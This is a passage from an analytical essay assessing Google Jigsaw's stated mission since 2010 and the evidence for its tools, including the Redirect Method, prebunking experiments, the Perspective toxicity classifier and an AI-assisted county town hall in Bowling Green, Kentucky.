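# Google Jigsaw's theory of change and its critics

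## What Jigsaw said it was for, 2010 to 2026

Jigsaw is a small unit inside Google that builds technology to reduce political and social problems, including censorship, violent extremism and online abuse. It has no revenue of its own. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, set it up in 2010 as Google Ideas and put Jared Cohen in charge. Cohen came from the US State Department. According to Goldman Sachs' profile *Jared Cohen*, he had served since 2006 on its Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house policy office, and advised Condoleezza Rice and Hillary Clinton.

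The unit has changed its place in the company twice. Google reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, in 2015, and in February 2016 Schmidt, by then Alphabet's executive chairman, renamed Google Ideas as Jigsaw. Reporters disagreed about its new status. CNN, in *Google's Jigsaw will 'tackle toughest geopolitical challenges'*, described an independent unit under Alphabet, while IBTimes UK, in *Alphabet rebrands Google Ideas as tech incubator Jigsaw*, repeated a report that it would not stand alone like Alphabet's other companies. Early in 2020 Alphabet moved it back into Google, as The Information first reported. Li (2020), in *Alphabet’s Jigsaw incubator is now back under Google*, put its staff at about 60 and wrote that Cohen would report to Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president of global affairs, but that daily work would not change. Cohen left for the bank Goldman Sachs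 in 2022, and Yasmin Green, who had run research and development, took over that July. Election Task Force's *Yasmin Green* describes her as Cohen's first hire.

A theory of change is the chain of causes by which an organisation expects its actions to produce the result it wants. A charity that hands out mosquito nets expects that people will sleep under them, that mosquitoes will bite fewer people, and that fewer children will die of malaria. A researcher can check each link. Jigsaw's chains are harder to check because they end in political outcomes, which many other things also affect. Its leaders have described its purpose in four main ways since 2010. Those descriptions are evidence only of intent, and cannot establish that a tool worked or that the stated motive was the only one.

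| Statement of purpose | Problem | Who should benefit | What the tools do | Expected political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think/do tank", 2010 | Repressive states, armed groups and criminal networks | Citizens and activists, mostly abroad | Connect people and map hidden networks | Citizens gain power against those who coerce them |
| "Toughest geopolitical challenges", 2016 | Extremism, censorship and digital attacks | "Vulnerable populations", journalists, activists | Keep websites and accounts safe, reach possible recruits | Information keeps flowing and violent groups weaken |
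| "Threats to open societies", until 2025 | The same, plus disinformation and harassment | Internet users generally, above all those whom abuse drives away | Identify or counter harmful speech | More people can take part in public debate |
| "Deficit in structural agency", 2025–26 | People feel cut off from decisions | Residents and voters | Gather opinions and summarise them with AI | Leaders learn what people want and can act on it |

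### Connecting citizens against states

In a September 2010 interview with *Foreign Policy*, Cohen called the new unit "basically a think/do tank", a policy research group that also builds things. *Jared Cohen starts Google Ideas* (Weintraub, 2010) reproduces passages in which he said he had modelled it on Policy Planning, which brings together people from inside and outside government to work on a problem. The unit's subjects might range from counterterrorism and nonproliferation to development and "citizen empowerment". Asked what Google could do that the State Department could not, Cohen first cited engineers, since the department did not have a couple of hundred people who could build things. He also mentioned money, and said some topics were very sensitive for a government to handle. That last reason treats distance from government as an advantage, but it is also the most open to a hostile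 reading, because it could equally describe a company doing what a government would rather not do openly.

Schmidt and Cohen (2010) made the causal argument behind the unit that autumn in *The Digital Disruption*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote about "connection technologies", their term for tools that link people to information and to each other. Cheap phones and internet access let people form groups across borders and publish without the old intermediaries. These groups "empower citizens at the expense of governments", and governments would face "mini-rebellions" by people with little more than mobile phones. Schmidt and Cohen did not think the result would always be good, and said the same tools would make room for autocracy as well as democracy. But they gave technology companies a large part in the outcome, arguing that private firms' products were already proving more useful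 to citizens abroad than state aid or diplomacy.

Weintraub (2010), in *Jared Cohen and Eric Schmidt co-author Foreign Affairs piece*, quoted at length their examples from three countries. In Colombia in 2008, an unemployed engineer, Oscar Morales, used Facebook and Skype to organise an enormous march against the FARC guerrillas. In Moldova in 2009, young protesters used Twitter to draw the world's attention to a rigged election, and a new vote brought in a different government. In Iran the same year, activists spread videos and messages disputing the result of the presidential election. Only Moldova comes close to a case of connected citizens changing their government, because the Iranian result stood and the Colombian march was against an armed group. Even the Moldovan example shows only that protesters used the tools, not that they would have failed without them.

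Schmidt and Cohen had written that in many cases "the only thing holding the opposition back" was a lack of tools for organising and communicating. Patrick Meier, who was writing a dissertation on these questions, answered in a piece also titled *The Digital Disruption* that tools do not supply planning or strategy (Meier, 2010). In his account, successful civil resistance depends on choosing tactics in the right order and training people over time, and without these a string of mini-rebellions does not become anything larger. He did agree that rulers depend on the obedience of many people, and that public disobedience can wear that obedience down. The dispute was over what opposition movements mostly lack. A software company can help them a great deal if they mostly lack communications, but only marginally if they mostly lack organisation.

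Schmidt and Cohen extended the argument in their 2013 book, *The New Digital Age*. The publisher's description, reprinted in Designers & Books' *The New Digital Age*, presents the balance of power between citizen and state as one of the book's main questions. Part of their answer was that current network technology "truly favors the citizens". The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *The Coming Arab Backlash* later cited that line as an example of cheerleading for universal connectivity. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The New Digital Age by Jared Cohen and Eric Schmidt* granted that they gave ample attention to oppressive uses of technology, but complained that they told individuals how to adapt to the loss of privacy and said little about laws or norms that might prevent it.

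### From summits to software

In its early years, Google Ideas mostly brought people together. In July 2012 it held a summit in Los Angeles called "Illicit Networks: Forces in Opposition" with the Council on Foreign Relations (a US foreign policy institute) and the Tribeca Film Festival. Former traffickers and arms dealers met survivors, officials and engineers. Stewart Patrick, of the Council, said in his closing remarks that the aim was to use technology to "expose, map, and disrupt" criminal networks. The theory was that such networks survive because their activities are scattered across borders and hidden in records, and that software can find the pattern.

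In *Tech for Change*, Cohen described two projects of this kind. Google Ideas was working with Brazil's Igarapé Institute to map the trade in small arms, using more than a million data points on imports and exports. It had also connected investigative journalists with Palantir, a data analysis company, whose software helped them trace the illegal trade in human tissue through more than a million companies, people, documents and events for a four-part series. These are results at the "expose" and "map" stages. Someone with the power to arrest or regulate has to act on the map to disrupt a network, and Cohen did not report a fall in trafficking.

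Cohen was more modest here than in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that people, not technology, get children out of gangs, and that technology helps those people work better and on a larger scale. He also wrote that Google "is not a state and does not have a foreign policy", but that it does have values, including the belief that technology is part of the solution even where it is part of the problem. That belief has remained through every later change to the mission statement.

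Project Shield, which began in 2013, has a much shorter causal chain. A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic from many machines until it fails. Shield passes a site's traffic through Google's network, which filters out the attack. When Google opened the free service to all news sites in February 2016, its announcement, *Protecting the world's news from digital attack*, described these attacks as a form of censorship that almost anyone could carry out cheaply, and linked the tool to reporting that "exposes wrongdoing, causes upset and brings about change". Jigsaw now says in *Protecting Essential Information from Digital Attacks* that Shield protects more than 3,000 sites. The first link, that filtering keeps a website working, is plausible on engineering grounds and easy to observe. The later links depend on what the journalists publish and who reads it.

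Outline applies similar reasoning to readers. It is software for running virtual private networks, which encrypt a person's traffic and send it through a server elsewhere, so that a local censor cannot see or block the site they are visiting. Digital rights organisations run the servers. More recently Jigsaw released a version that developers can build into their own apps, so that users don't have to search for a working network during a crackdown. In *Protecting Free Speech for Tens of Millions Around the World*, Jigsaw says more than thirty million people use apps with Outline, including users of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's app. Its example of the problem is Iran in 2019, where security forces killed over 300 civilians during an internet blackout. The example fits the tool imperfectly, because a virtual private network needs some connection to the outside world. Outline therefore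 helps much less in a full shutdown than when a censor blocks sites.

By the time Schmidt announced the new name in 2016, the unit's purpose had become making products of this sort. He described its mission as using technology to tackle "the toughest geopolitical challenges", and named violent extremism, censorship and digital attacks. Reisinger (2016), in *Google’s Plan To Fight ‘Violent Extremism’*, lists further targets from the same statement, including money laundering, police brutality and human trafficking. The unit aimed to help "the world's most vulnerable populations", especially people coming online for the first time in places with daily censorship, corruption or violence. In the 2010 version, connection itself gave these people power. By 2016 they were already getting connected, and the task was to protect them online and stop violent groups from using the same network. The Redirect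 Method, which showed adverts to people searching for extremist material, belongs to this stage.

Jigsaw gave a technical reason for the relaunch. Quartz's *Inside Alphabet's Jigsaw, the powerful tech incubator that could reshape geopolitics* (2016) reports a representative's explanation that the products had grown more complex and drew more heavily on Alphabet's engineers and computing power. The article also infers a "drift in mandate". In its account, Google created the unit to think ahead about ethical problems in its own business, such as extremist preachers on YouTube and censorship demands from China, but Jigsaw turned its attention to the failings of others. Cohen's 2010 interview supports only part of that history, since he was already talking about counterterrorism and development and never described a review of Google's own conduct.

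An article in Quartz was more sympathetic to Jigsaw on the charge that it was imposing Western politics abroad. To qualify for Project Shield, a news site only had to show that it was not state-sponsored or on a terrorist watch list. Jigsaw did not ask whether the site was democratic or pro-American, and it protected outlets on both sides of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The writer worried, however, that keeping a regime's critics online might shift the local balance of power or even provoke violence, and that Jigsaw, unlike medical charities in war zones, had no worked-out policy for weighing such effects.

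### The threat moves to users, then to silence

Jigsaw's stated purpose shifted gradually from geopolitics to "open societies". The Paris Peace Forum's *Jigsaw* (2018) still referred to "global security challenges", but its list now included protecting people from online harassment. In February 2020 the website referred to issues that "threaten our society", in text quoted by Li. The phrase later became "threats to open societies", which was still on Jigsaw's home page in September 2025, under the promise of "scalable solutions". An open society usually means one with free expression, free access to information and accountable government. Jigsaw did not strictly define "threats to open societies", which covered state censorship as well as harassment and disinformation, much of which comes from ordinary users.

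That was a large change in who Jigsaw said caused the problem. Patricia Georgiou, Jigsaw's director of partnerships, argued in Google's *Toxicity online* that abuse falls hardest on women and minorities, and that people use it to push them out of public discussion. In one survey, 63% of women journalists had faced threats or harassment online, and roughly 40% of those said they had avoided certain stories as a result. A tool that helps a journalist document and manage abuse, such as Jigsaw's Harassment Manager, should therefore let her keep reporting and the public keep hearing from her. Jigsaw applied similar reasoning to whole comment sections with Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity and closes at the end of 2026. Against disinformation, it used prebunking, which teaches people to recognise manipulation before they meet it.

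The survey figures support the early part of this chain, that abuse silences people, but they do not show how much speech a tool would restore, or how much legitimate speech a moderator using one might remove. In 2016, when Jigsaw was developing its first comment-moderation models, Quartz had already pointed out that an organisation devoted to opposing censorship was now helping publishers suppress comments. The writer thought Jigsaw could make a strong case for doing so, since abuse also stops people from speaking, but noted that it had not done so publicly.

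In the fourth version, the threat is less an adversary than a "deficit in structural agency", which Jigsaw's *Building for Agency in the AI Era* (2025) describes as the gap "between the desire to shape our world and the ability to do so". By July 2026 the same words opened Jigsaw's home page. Jigsaw's example is an AI-supported town hall in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Yasmin Green explained the thinking on the TechStuff podcast (*Big Tech, Small Town w/ Yasmin Green*, 2025). Her team had spent time with residents who stayed away from local politics, and found that they thought they lacked expertise or that nobody would listen. In this account, officials therefore need to be able to promise people a hearing, and AI makes the promise credible by sorting thousands of comments into something officials can read and residents can check. More people then take part, and leaders can act with better knowledge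 of public opinion.

This chain ends in two different results: people feel heard, and they have more influence over decisions. Green called feeling heard "a human need" in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025), but people can feel heard without gaining the influence that Jigsaw's definition of the deficit requires. Green accepted on TechStuff that acting on the Bowling Green proposals was up to local leaders, which leaves the decisive step outside Jigsaw's control, as it was with the map of the arms trade.

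Green gave two reasons for the new direction. Extremism had been neglected when Jigsaw took it up, but by 2025 the field was "very crowded" and regulators were involved, and she wanted Jigsaw to work where others did not. Conversational AI had also arrived around the time she became chief executive, and she did not think it inevitable that people would keep "voice and choice" as the technology spread. The host of TechStuff asked how a unit without revenue copes in a company that is making cuts. Green replied that it serves Google's long-term interest to have a group that looks for what might go wrong and makes progress for which Google can take credit. Jigsaw had lost staff in 2023, so money may well have influenced its choice of work. Nothing she said confirms this, and her answer better explains why Google keeps Jigsaw than why the mission changed.

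Jigsaw's commitment to scale has barely changed. Cohen wanted technology to extend the reach of people already fighting extremism, and Green wants a town meeting that thousands can attend. In each case Jigsaw takes a social problem and looks for the part that software can handle cheaply for very many people. Jigsaw has also kept its older tools, though the descriptions of them have changed. In 2016 Google presented Project Shield as a defence against censorship, and in 2018 it appeared among answers to global security challenges. Jigsaw's 2026 home page includes it among the technologies that "give people greater agency in the world around them".

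## Trials of steering people away from extremism and disinformation

Jillian York, director for international freedom of expression at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, doubted in 2019 that Jigsaw had been particularly effective. She thought some of its tools were useful, but asked in Vice's *Google's Jigsaw Was Supposed to Save the Internet*, "Has Jigsaw done any empirical research into the efficacy of their methods?" Jigsaw had published figures by then, mostly about the Redirect Method, but they measured whether people clicked and watched. Its main controlled trials, of prebunking, appeared in 2022.

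### The Redirect Method

The method uses ordinary search advertising. Just as a shoe shop pays Google to show its advert to people who search for shoes, Jigsaw's partners paid to reach people who searched for material from the Islamic State (ISIS). Yasmin Green explained the steps at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016).

Jigsaw first needed search terms that distinguish ISIS sympathisers from people following the news. Its researchers studied propaganda, interviewed former members and chose supporters' slogans, the names of ISIS media outlets and, in Arabic, the respectful "al-Dawla" (the state) over the derogatory "Daesh". New Tactics' *The Redirect Method* puts the list at about 1,500 Arabic and 1,000 English terms. Someone who typed one of them might see an advert above the search results, on another website or before a YouTube video. Moonshot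 CVE, a start-up that works against violent extremism, wrote the English adverts, and Quantum Communications wrote the Arabic ones. The adverts avoided moralising and addressed questions that ISIS raised, such as whether its rule was religiously legitimate. Each advert linked to a YouTube playlist. The playlists drew on 116 existing videos from more than 83 creators, including imams, citizen journalists and defectors. Jigsaw used these videos because it thought sympathisers would trust them more than official messages.

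The next step in the theory is for the viewer to change course. Green said Jigsaw was betting on "people with more and better information making better informed choices". She described a British girl who had tried to join ISIS at 13, expecting an "Islamic Disneyworld". The girl had not seen the reports of beheadings because, she said, she only looked at the stuff she liked. The story supports Green's view that some recruits are badly informed, but it also suggests that they may not watch a correction.

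The pilot ran for eight weeks. Green said it reached 320,000 people, who watched over half a million minutes of video, or just over a minute and a half each. New Tactics counts about 58,000 of them in English and 263,000 in Arabic, and reports that people clicked the pilot's adverts three to four times as often as an average advert. Ross Frenett, Moonshot's co-founder, said that some adverts had click rates above 10% and others below 1%.

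So Jigsaw could find people looking for ISIS material and get many of them to open a video opposing the group. But Frenett's own account shows why clicks are poor evidence that the videos persuaded anyone. The most successful adverts looked as though they might lead to ISIS content, and a few viewers asked whether one video was an advert for the group. A click may therefore reflect only the interest that prompted the search. Viewing time is somewhat better evidence, since people who feel tricked can leave, but Frenett also said that viewers who gave a video a thumbs down still tended to watch it through and go on to the next. Total viewing time doesn't distinguish committed supporters watching in anger from doubters who are losing faith.

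Green acknowledged that Jigsaw could not measure how many people the campaign had dissuaded from going to ISIS territory. Estimating that requires a control group. Jigsaw could randomly divide people who search for the same terms, show the adverts to half, and compare what both halves search for and watch over the following months. Without a control group, it could easily credit the videos with a change that was happening anyway. Richard Stengel, a State Department official on the same panel, cited a Defense Department estimate that the flow of foreign fighters to Iraq and Syria had already fallen by 80 or 90 percent. Even a good trial would mostly measure online behaviour, because so few people who search for propaganda go on to violence that a difference in attacks or departures would be very hard to detect.

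Frenett promised roughly this design for the second round, which took place in North America and added the violent far right, but the published results were more limited. Axios' *‘Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018) reports that Moonshot diverted 1,300 people in 56,000 attempts. Moonshot used a control group for a separate question, showing adverts for mental health services to people making extremist searches and to a comparison group. The extremist searchers were 48% more likely to click, and those searching for the most violent content were 115% more likely. This may help show who these people are and what help they might accept, but it doesn't show whether the counter-extremist videos work.

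Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein assessed the method for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in 2018. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) gives click rates from their report of 3.2% for the jihadist campaign and 2.2% for the far-right one, against an average of 3.2% for search adverts. It gives viewing times of 10 to 59 seconds. Axios had described what appears to be the same round as 20% more effective than the average Google search advert, which implies an average of about 1.9%. Whether the adverts did better than ordinary advertising therefore depends on the benchmark. Helmus and Klein concluded that the campaign could show its audience alternative messages, but they did not test the videos' effect on attitudes or behaviour. They suggested asking former extremists to judge the material, or analysing viewers' comments.

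The method spread anyway. In July 2017 YouTube began showing a playlist to people who searched for certain terms, and said it would judge success by how much they engaged with the videos. The next year the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, argued that YouTube's efforts were falling short (CBS News, *YouTube's efforts to combat extremist videos falling short, researchers say*). By the time of the European Commission's *The Redirect Method* (2023), Moonshot had taken the method to more than 39 countries and still evaluated it in-house by counting impressions, clicks and watch time.

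This weakness is common in the field. *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) found 30 evaluations of 25 live campaigns and judged that there was limited evidence that such campaigns work. A company that can see what its users do next can measure the effects better. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes tests in which Facebook compared users who had seen messages against Islamist extremism with users who had not. Jigsaw was unusually well placed to try something similar because Google owns both the search engine and the video site that the Redirect Method uses, although tracking individuals' extremist searches for months would raise serious privacy problems.

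William McCants, who chaired the Brookings event, raised a different worry, the "Orwellian tones" of a technology company challenging people's ideas while the US government applauds. Green answered that Jigsaw was widening access to information with tools that anyone could use. McCants then asked whether an ISIS supporter could buy adverts in the same way, and Green said that Google's policies forbid terrorist advertising. The tools are therefore open only to those whom Google approves, though few people would want Google to allow terrorist advertising.

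### Prebunking in controlled experiments

The evidence for prebunking is much stronger. Jigsaw helped psychologists at Cambridge and elsewhere make five animated videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options), scapegoating, and attacks on a person instead of their argument. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, explains the technique and gives a harmless example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the videos in six controlled experiments and then on YouTube. Beth Goldberg, one of the team, worked at Jigsaw.

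The six "laboratory" experiments were online surveys of about 6,480 Americans in total. The researchers randomly assigned each person to watch either a prebunking video or one about freezer burn. Participants then saw ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in a manipulative or a neutral version. On a seven-point scale, they rated whether each post used the technique, how confident they were in that judgement, how trustworthy the post was and how likely they were to share it. For every rating except confidence, the main outcome was "discernment", the gap between a person's average ratings of neutral and manipulative posts.

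The table gives the differences between the two groups as Cohen's *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A *d* of 0.2 means the average viewer of a prebunking video did better than about 58% of the control group, and a *d* of 0.68 means better than about 75%. An asterisk marks results that chance could easily explain.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Confidence | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
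|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | Not asked | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.04* | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos clearly taught people to recognise the techniques, and the benefit did not vary consistently with their politics, education or other traits. But the effects were smallest on sharing, which matters most for the spread of disinformation. The researchers also measured only what people said they would share, minutes after watching, and not what they went on to share.

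For the YouTube test, the team ran two of the videos, one on emotional language and one on false dichotomies, as skippable adverts. Over 15 days, the adverts reached about 5.4 million Americans, of whom about 967,000 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one question, which asked them to identify the technique, if any, in a made-up headline. One headline presented better schools and less street crime as the only two choices, although a country could pursue both. The researchers collected 11,432 answers from viewers and 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video.

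Viewers chose the right answer about 5% more often. The effect was 0.09 on Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions. If half the control group had answered correctly, about 54.5% of the viewers would have done so. The researchers had set 0.10 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so the overall result fell just short. The false-dichotomy video passed that threshold at 0.13, but the emotional-language video did not, at 0.05. Selection may explain part of the overall gain, because the viewers had let an advert run for 30 seconds, while the control group included people who would have skipped it. At about five cents a view, a small real effect could still be worth paying for if it changes what people believe or share, but the YouTube test did not measure either.

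### Suspicion, memory and real feeds

Prebunking can also lead people to distrust everything. The laboratory experiments included neutral posts to account for this, but a rise in discernment alone doesn't rule it out. If someone's trust in manipulative posts falls from 4 to 2 and their trust in neutral posts falls from 5 to 4, their discernment (the gap between the two) doubles even though they trust neutral posts less. The YouTube test was worse because every headline contained a manipulation technique, so a viewer who had just heard about false dichotomies and now saw them everywhere would have scored perfectly.

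Later research somewhat eases the worry that prebunking makes people suspicious of true and false information alike. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), cites a review of many experiments in which prebunking made people better at telling true from false.

Estimates of how long the effects last vary. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people, in which the effects of texts and videos could last a month while those of games faded faster. Reminders strengthened the effects. According to the consensus statement, the effects last at least a week without reminders and three months or more with them. An earlier study of Jigsaw's emotional-language video found that its effect wore off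 within 48 hours. An advertiser can pay to show reminders, but lasting protection then costs more than the low price of a single view.

*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use the skill that prebunking teaches. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed, liking or sharing posts as they normally would, and partway through watched either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one. Across four experiments with 3,832 people, the prebunking video reduced the sharing of manipulative posts only in the most artificial setting, where every post was invented and emotional language was the only manipulation. The effect there was 0.16, close to the 0.21 of the original experiment. It disappeared when the researchers mixed in invented posts that used other techniques, and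 they found no meaningful effect with real tweets.

The experiments with real tweets are a somewhat unfair test, because the researchers selected posts for emotional wording and plenty of emotional posts are honest. The absence of an effect is even mildly reassuring, since the video didn't put people off ordinary emotional posts. The result from the mixed feed of invented posts is harder to explain away. That feed contained clear cases of the technique the video teaches people to recognize, and people shared them as much as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that people struggle to apply the lesson when nobody is asking them about it. That is a serious problem for campaigns as large as Google's, because the evaluators of one that reached 21 million Germans also asked viewers directly about manipulation.

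Researchers who support prebunking have also looked for changes in real behaviour. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025), another paper Goldberg co-wrote, reports tests of a 30-second version of the video as an advert on Twitter, now X. The researchers listed 967,640 followers of accounts that had posted misinformation, and assigned some to the video and some to a control advert. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the first of two trials, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to unreliable sites.

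This result is weak evidence against prebunking, because Twitter's privacy rules meant that only about 7.5% of the people on the list saw an advert. If the video had cut bad links by a tenth among those who saw it, the group average would have fallen by less than 1%. The data were also noisy. When Roozenbeek and colleagues compared behaviour over different periods before and after the campaign, they found statistically significant effects in opposite directions, so a researcher who chose a period after seeing the results could have reported a success.

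### The bought troll campaign

In 2018 Jigsaw studied the supply of disinformation by commissioning a campaign. Working with a security firm, it set up a website that criticised Joseph Stalin, then paid $250 to a Russian organisation that specialises in disinformation to attack the site for two weeks. The organisation produced 730 tweets from 25 accounts and about 100 forum posts, at roughly 30 cents a post, and also used fake websites.

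The experiment showed what one seller charged for one order, but it could not show whether the posts influenced anyone. Jigsaw had made up the site's content for the experiment, so the site had no established following for the trolls to win over. To detect persuasion, Jigsaw would have needed to know who read the posts and how their views compared with those of similar people who had not. A count of posts is even less informative than the Redirect Method's count of clicks, which at least shows that someone responded.

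According to Vice, critics attacked Jigsaw for paying a troll army at all. The sum was trivial, but Jigsaw had become a customer of a business that it wanted to see fail. The project was also close to the foreign meddling that such research is meant to expose, because a unit of an American company had secretly paid for both sides of an argument about Stalin, who is still a divisive figure in Russia. Jigsaw did not present the project to journalists until 2019, so for about a year people who had seen the posts had no way to learn that they were part of an experiment.

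Jigsaw defended the purchase as a demonstration of how easily someone can set up a disinformation campaign. It had also created its own target, so the trolls did not harass a real newspaper or activist. Placing an order tests whether a seller delivers, which a price list cannot do. These are reasonable answers to the complaint about payment, given how little Jigsaw paid. They are less convincing about the real people on Twitter and the forums, whom Jigsaw could have told much sooner.

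## What happened when the toxicity and deliberation tools were used

Most of the evidence on Jigsaw's toxicity and deliberation tools comes from observing them in use rather than from trials like those of the prebunking videos. Perspective, the free service that scores comments for toxicity, has run since 2017, and outside researchers know a lot about its faults. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. The deliberation tools were first used publicly on a large scale in 2025, and most figures about them come from Jigsaw and its partners.

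### How Perspective scores a comment

Jigsaw reasoned that abuse drives people out of discussions. A publisher without enough moderators to read every comment has to tolerate the abuse or close its comments. If software picks out the comments most likely to be abusive, moderators can start with those, the discussion stays open and more people take part. Jigsaw therefore defined a toxic comment partly by its effect, as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably drive others away from the conversation.

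Perspective's scores start with human judgments. In an early project with Wikimedia, Jigsaw had about 4,000 people judge whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were personal attacks. They labeled 100,000 comments, with ten judgments for each. A model learns which wording tends to go with which label. A website can then send Perspective a new comment and get back a score between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second, with separate scores for categories such as threats, insults and profanity.

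The score measures the model's confidence, not the severity of the comment. Jigsaw also adjusted the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, so they reflect that rate. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that set, it would mean about a 17% chance in a comment section where only 5% of comments are toxic, and most comments flagged at that score would be false alarms.

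Each site decides how to use the toxicity score. It can hold high-scoring comments for a moderator, as the New York Times did, or warn people as they type. Jigsaw's experimental browser extension Tune let readers choose how much toxicity they saw. A lower threshold for flagging comments catches more abuse but also more legitimate comments.

By 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, and its users included Vox Media as well as the Times. This shows that many sites found it worth using, but not how many comments they removed or whether anyone stayed in a discussion because of it.

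### What researchers found

The premise that toxicity makes people leave is contested. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds. Those people then spent less time on the sites, saw fewer adverts and consumed less content. Other researchers have found that toxic conversations on Twitter attract more replies than civil ones.

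I would not read this as showing that abuse silences nobody.

Time spent is an average over everyone, so it can rise when many readers stay to watch a fight, even if the person under attack leaves. But the experiment is evidence against treating toxicity as a fixed property of a text, since the same comment can repel one reader and hold another. It also suggests that a site may lose advertising revenue by hiding toxic posts.

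Jigsaw's labelling did not test the premise either. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave, but its instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it met only one of those conditions. A high score may therefore mean only that a comment is rude.

Perspective did badly when researchers used it to measure something else. Gervais and colleagues compared its scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of political incivility, and the best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil, with recall (*R*), the share of uncivil tweets that the software flags:

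F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect score is 1. If precision and recall were equal, 0.33 would mean that two in three flagged tweets were false alarms and that the software missed two in three uncivil tweets. But Jigsaw did not design Perspective to detect incivility, and a politician can be uncivil in polite words, for example by accusing an opponent of treason. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using toxicity as a stand-in for incivility than against using Perspective to moderate comments.

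Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a full record of changes. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded language change, but it made older results hard to compare with newer ones. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic output. Although the text had not changed, about 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, so a developer's model could have looked safer than a rival's only because it was tested later.

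Some developers, including Google, used Perspective to remove toxic text from their language models' training data. Researchers then used it to grade models. If Perspective wrongly flags text in a dialect as toxic, filtering leaves less of that dialect in the training data, and a test that relies on Perspective won't reveal the loss.

Studies have found that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. Jigsaw's own early tests found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective also often misses hatred that takes background knowledge to recognize. It gave one abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. These errors are a problem for Jigsaw's theory of change, because minorities were among the people Jigsaw most wanted to keep in the discussion. The tool makes the discussion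 worse for a gay commenter if a site holds his harmless post for review but lets through a politely worded attack on him.

In Jigsaw's favour, outsiders know about much of this because Jigsaw published its own findings. It released large sets of labelled comments, ran a public competition to reduce bias, and reported that raters' identities affect what they label toxic. It also studied the complaint that Perspective judges comments without seeing the surrounding conversation. Context changed some people's judgments but did not appear to make the software more accurate. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented, and that nobody can inspect its closed competitors in the same way. They also cite real-world tests in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed academic models, so a publisher may not have had a better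 option.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, "less demand for a standalone tool", and a shift in Jigsaw's mission to new challenges. Lower demand is plausible, because a site can now give a language model its own moderation policy in plain words, but Jigsaw gave no usage figures to support the claim.

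Jigsaw is not helping users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues contrast this with Meta, which transferred its testing platform Dynabench to a non-profit in 2022. They ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and rater instructions. They have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so researchers can compare new tools with the old scores, but without the model, nobody will be able to score new text the same way.

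### Bowling Green's online town hall

Perspective deals with comments a site may not want, while Jigsaw's sensemaking tools are for when there are more useful comments than anyone has time to read.

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and may have 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, wanted to hear from residents about this growth. He told PBS that 23 people would turn up to an ordinary town hall and 20 of them would be unhappy.

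The county and a local consultancy, Innovation Engine, began with a workshop in 2023 and built a network of about 100 volunteers, in eight groups covering subjects such as housing and public health. They then asked the public an open question about what people wanted to see in their community over the next 25 years, according to StateScoop. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* describes outreach through churches, mosques, one-to-one conversations and material in several languages.

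The online conversation, called What Could BG Be?, ran for 33 days from 14 February 2025 on Polis, an open-source platform. According to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, adults who lived, worked or spent time in the area could submit ideas anonymously and vote "yes", "no" or "pass/unsure" on other people's ideas. Moderators removed many submissions, mainly because they repeated others. Horowitz (2025), in *BG 2050*, reported about 5,500 statements by early March, nearly 3,500 of which remained after moderation.

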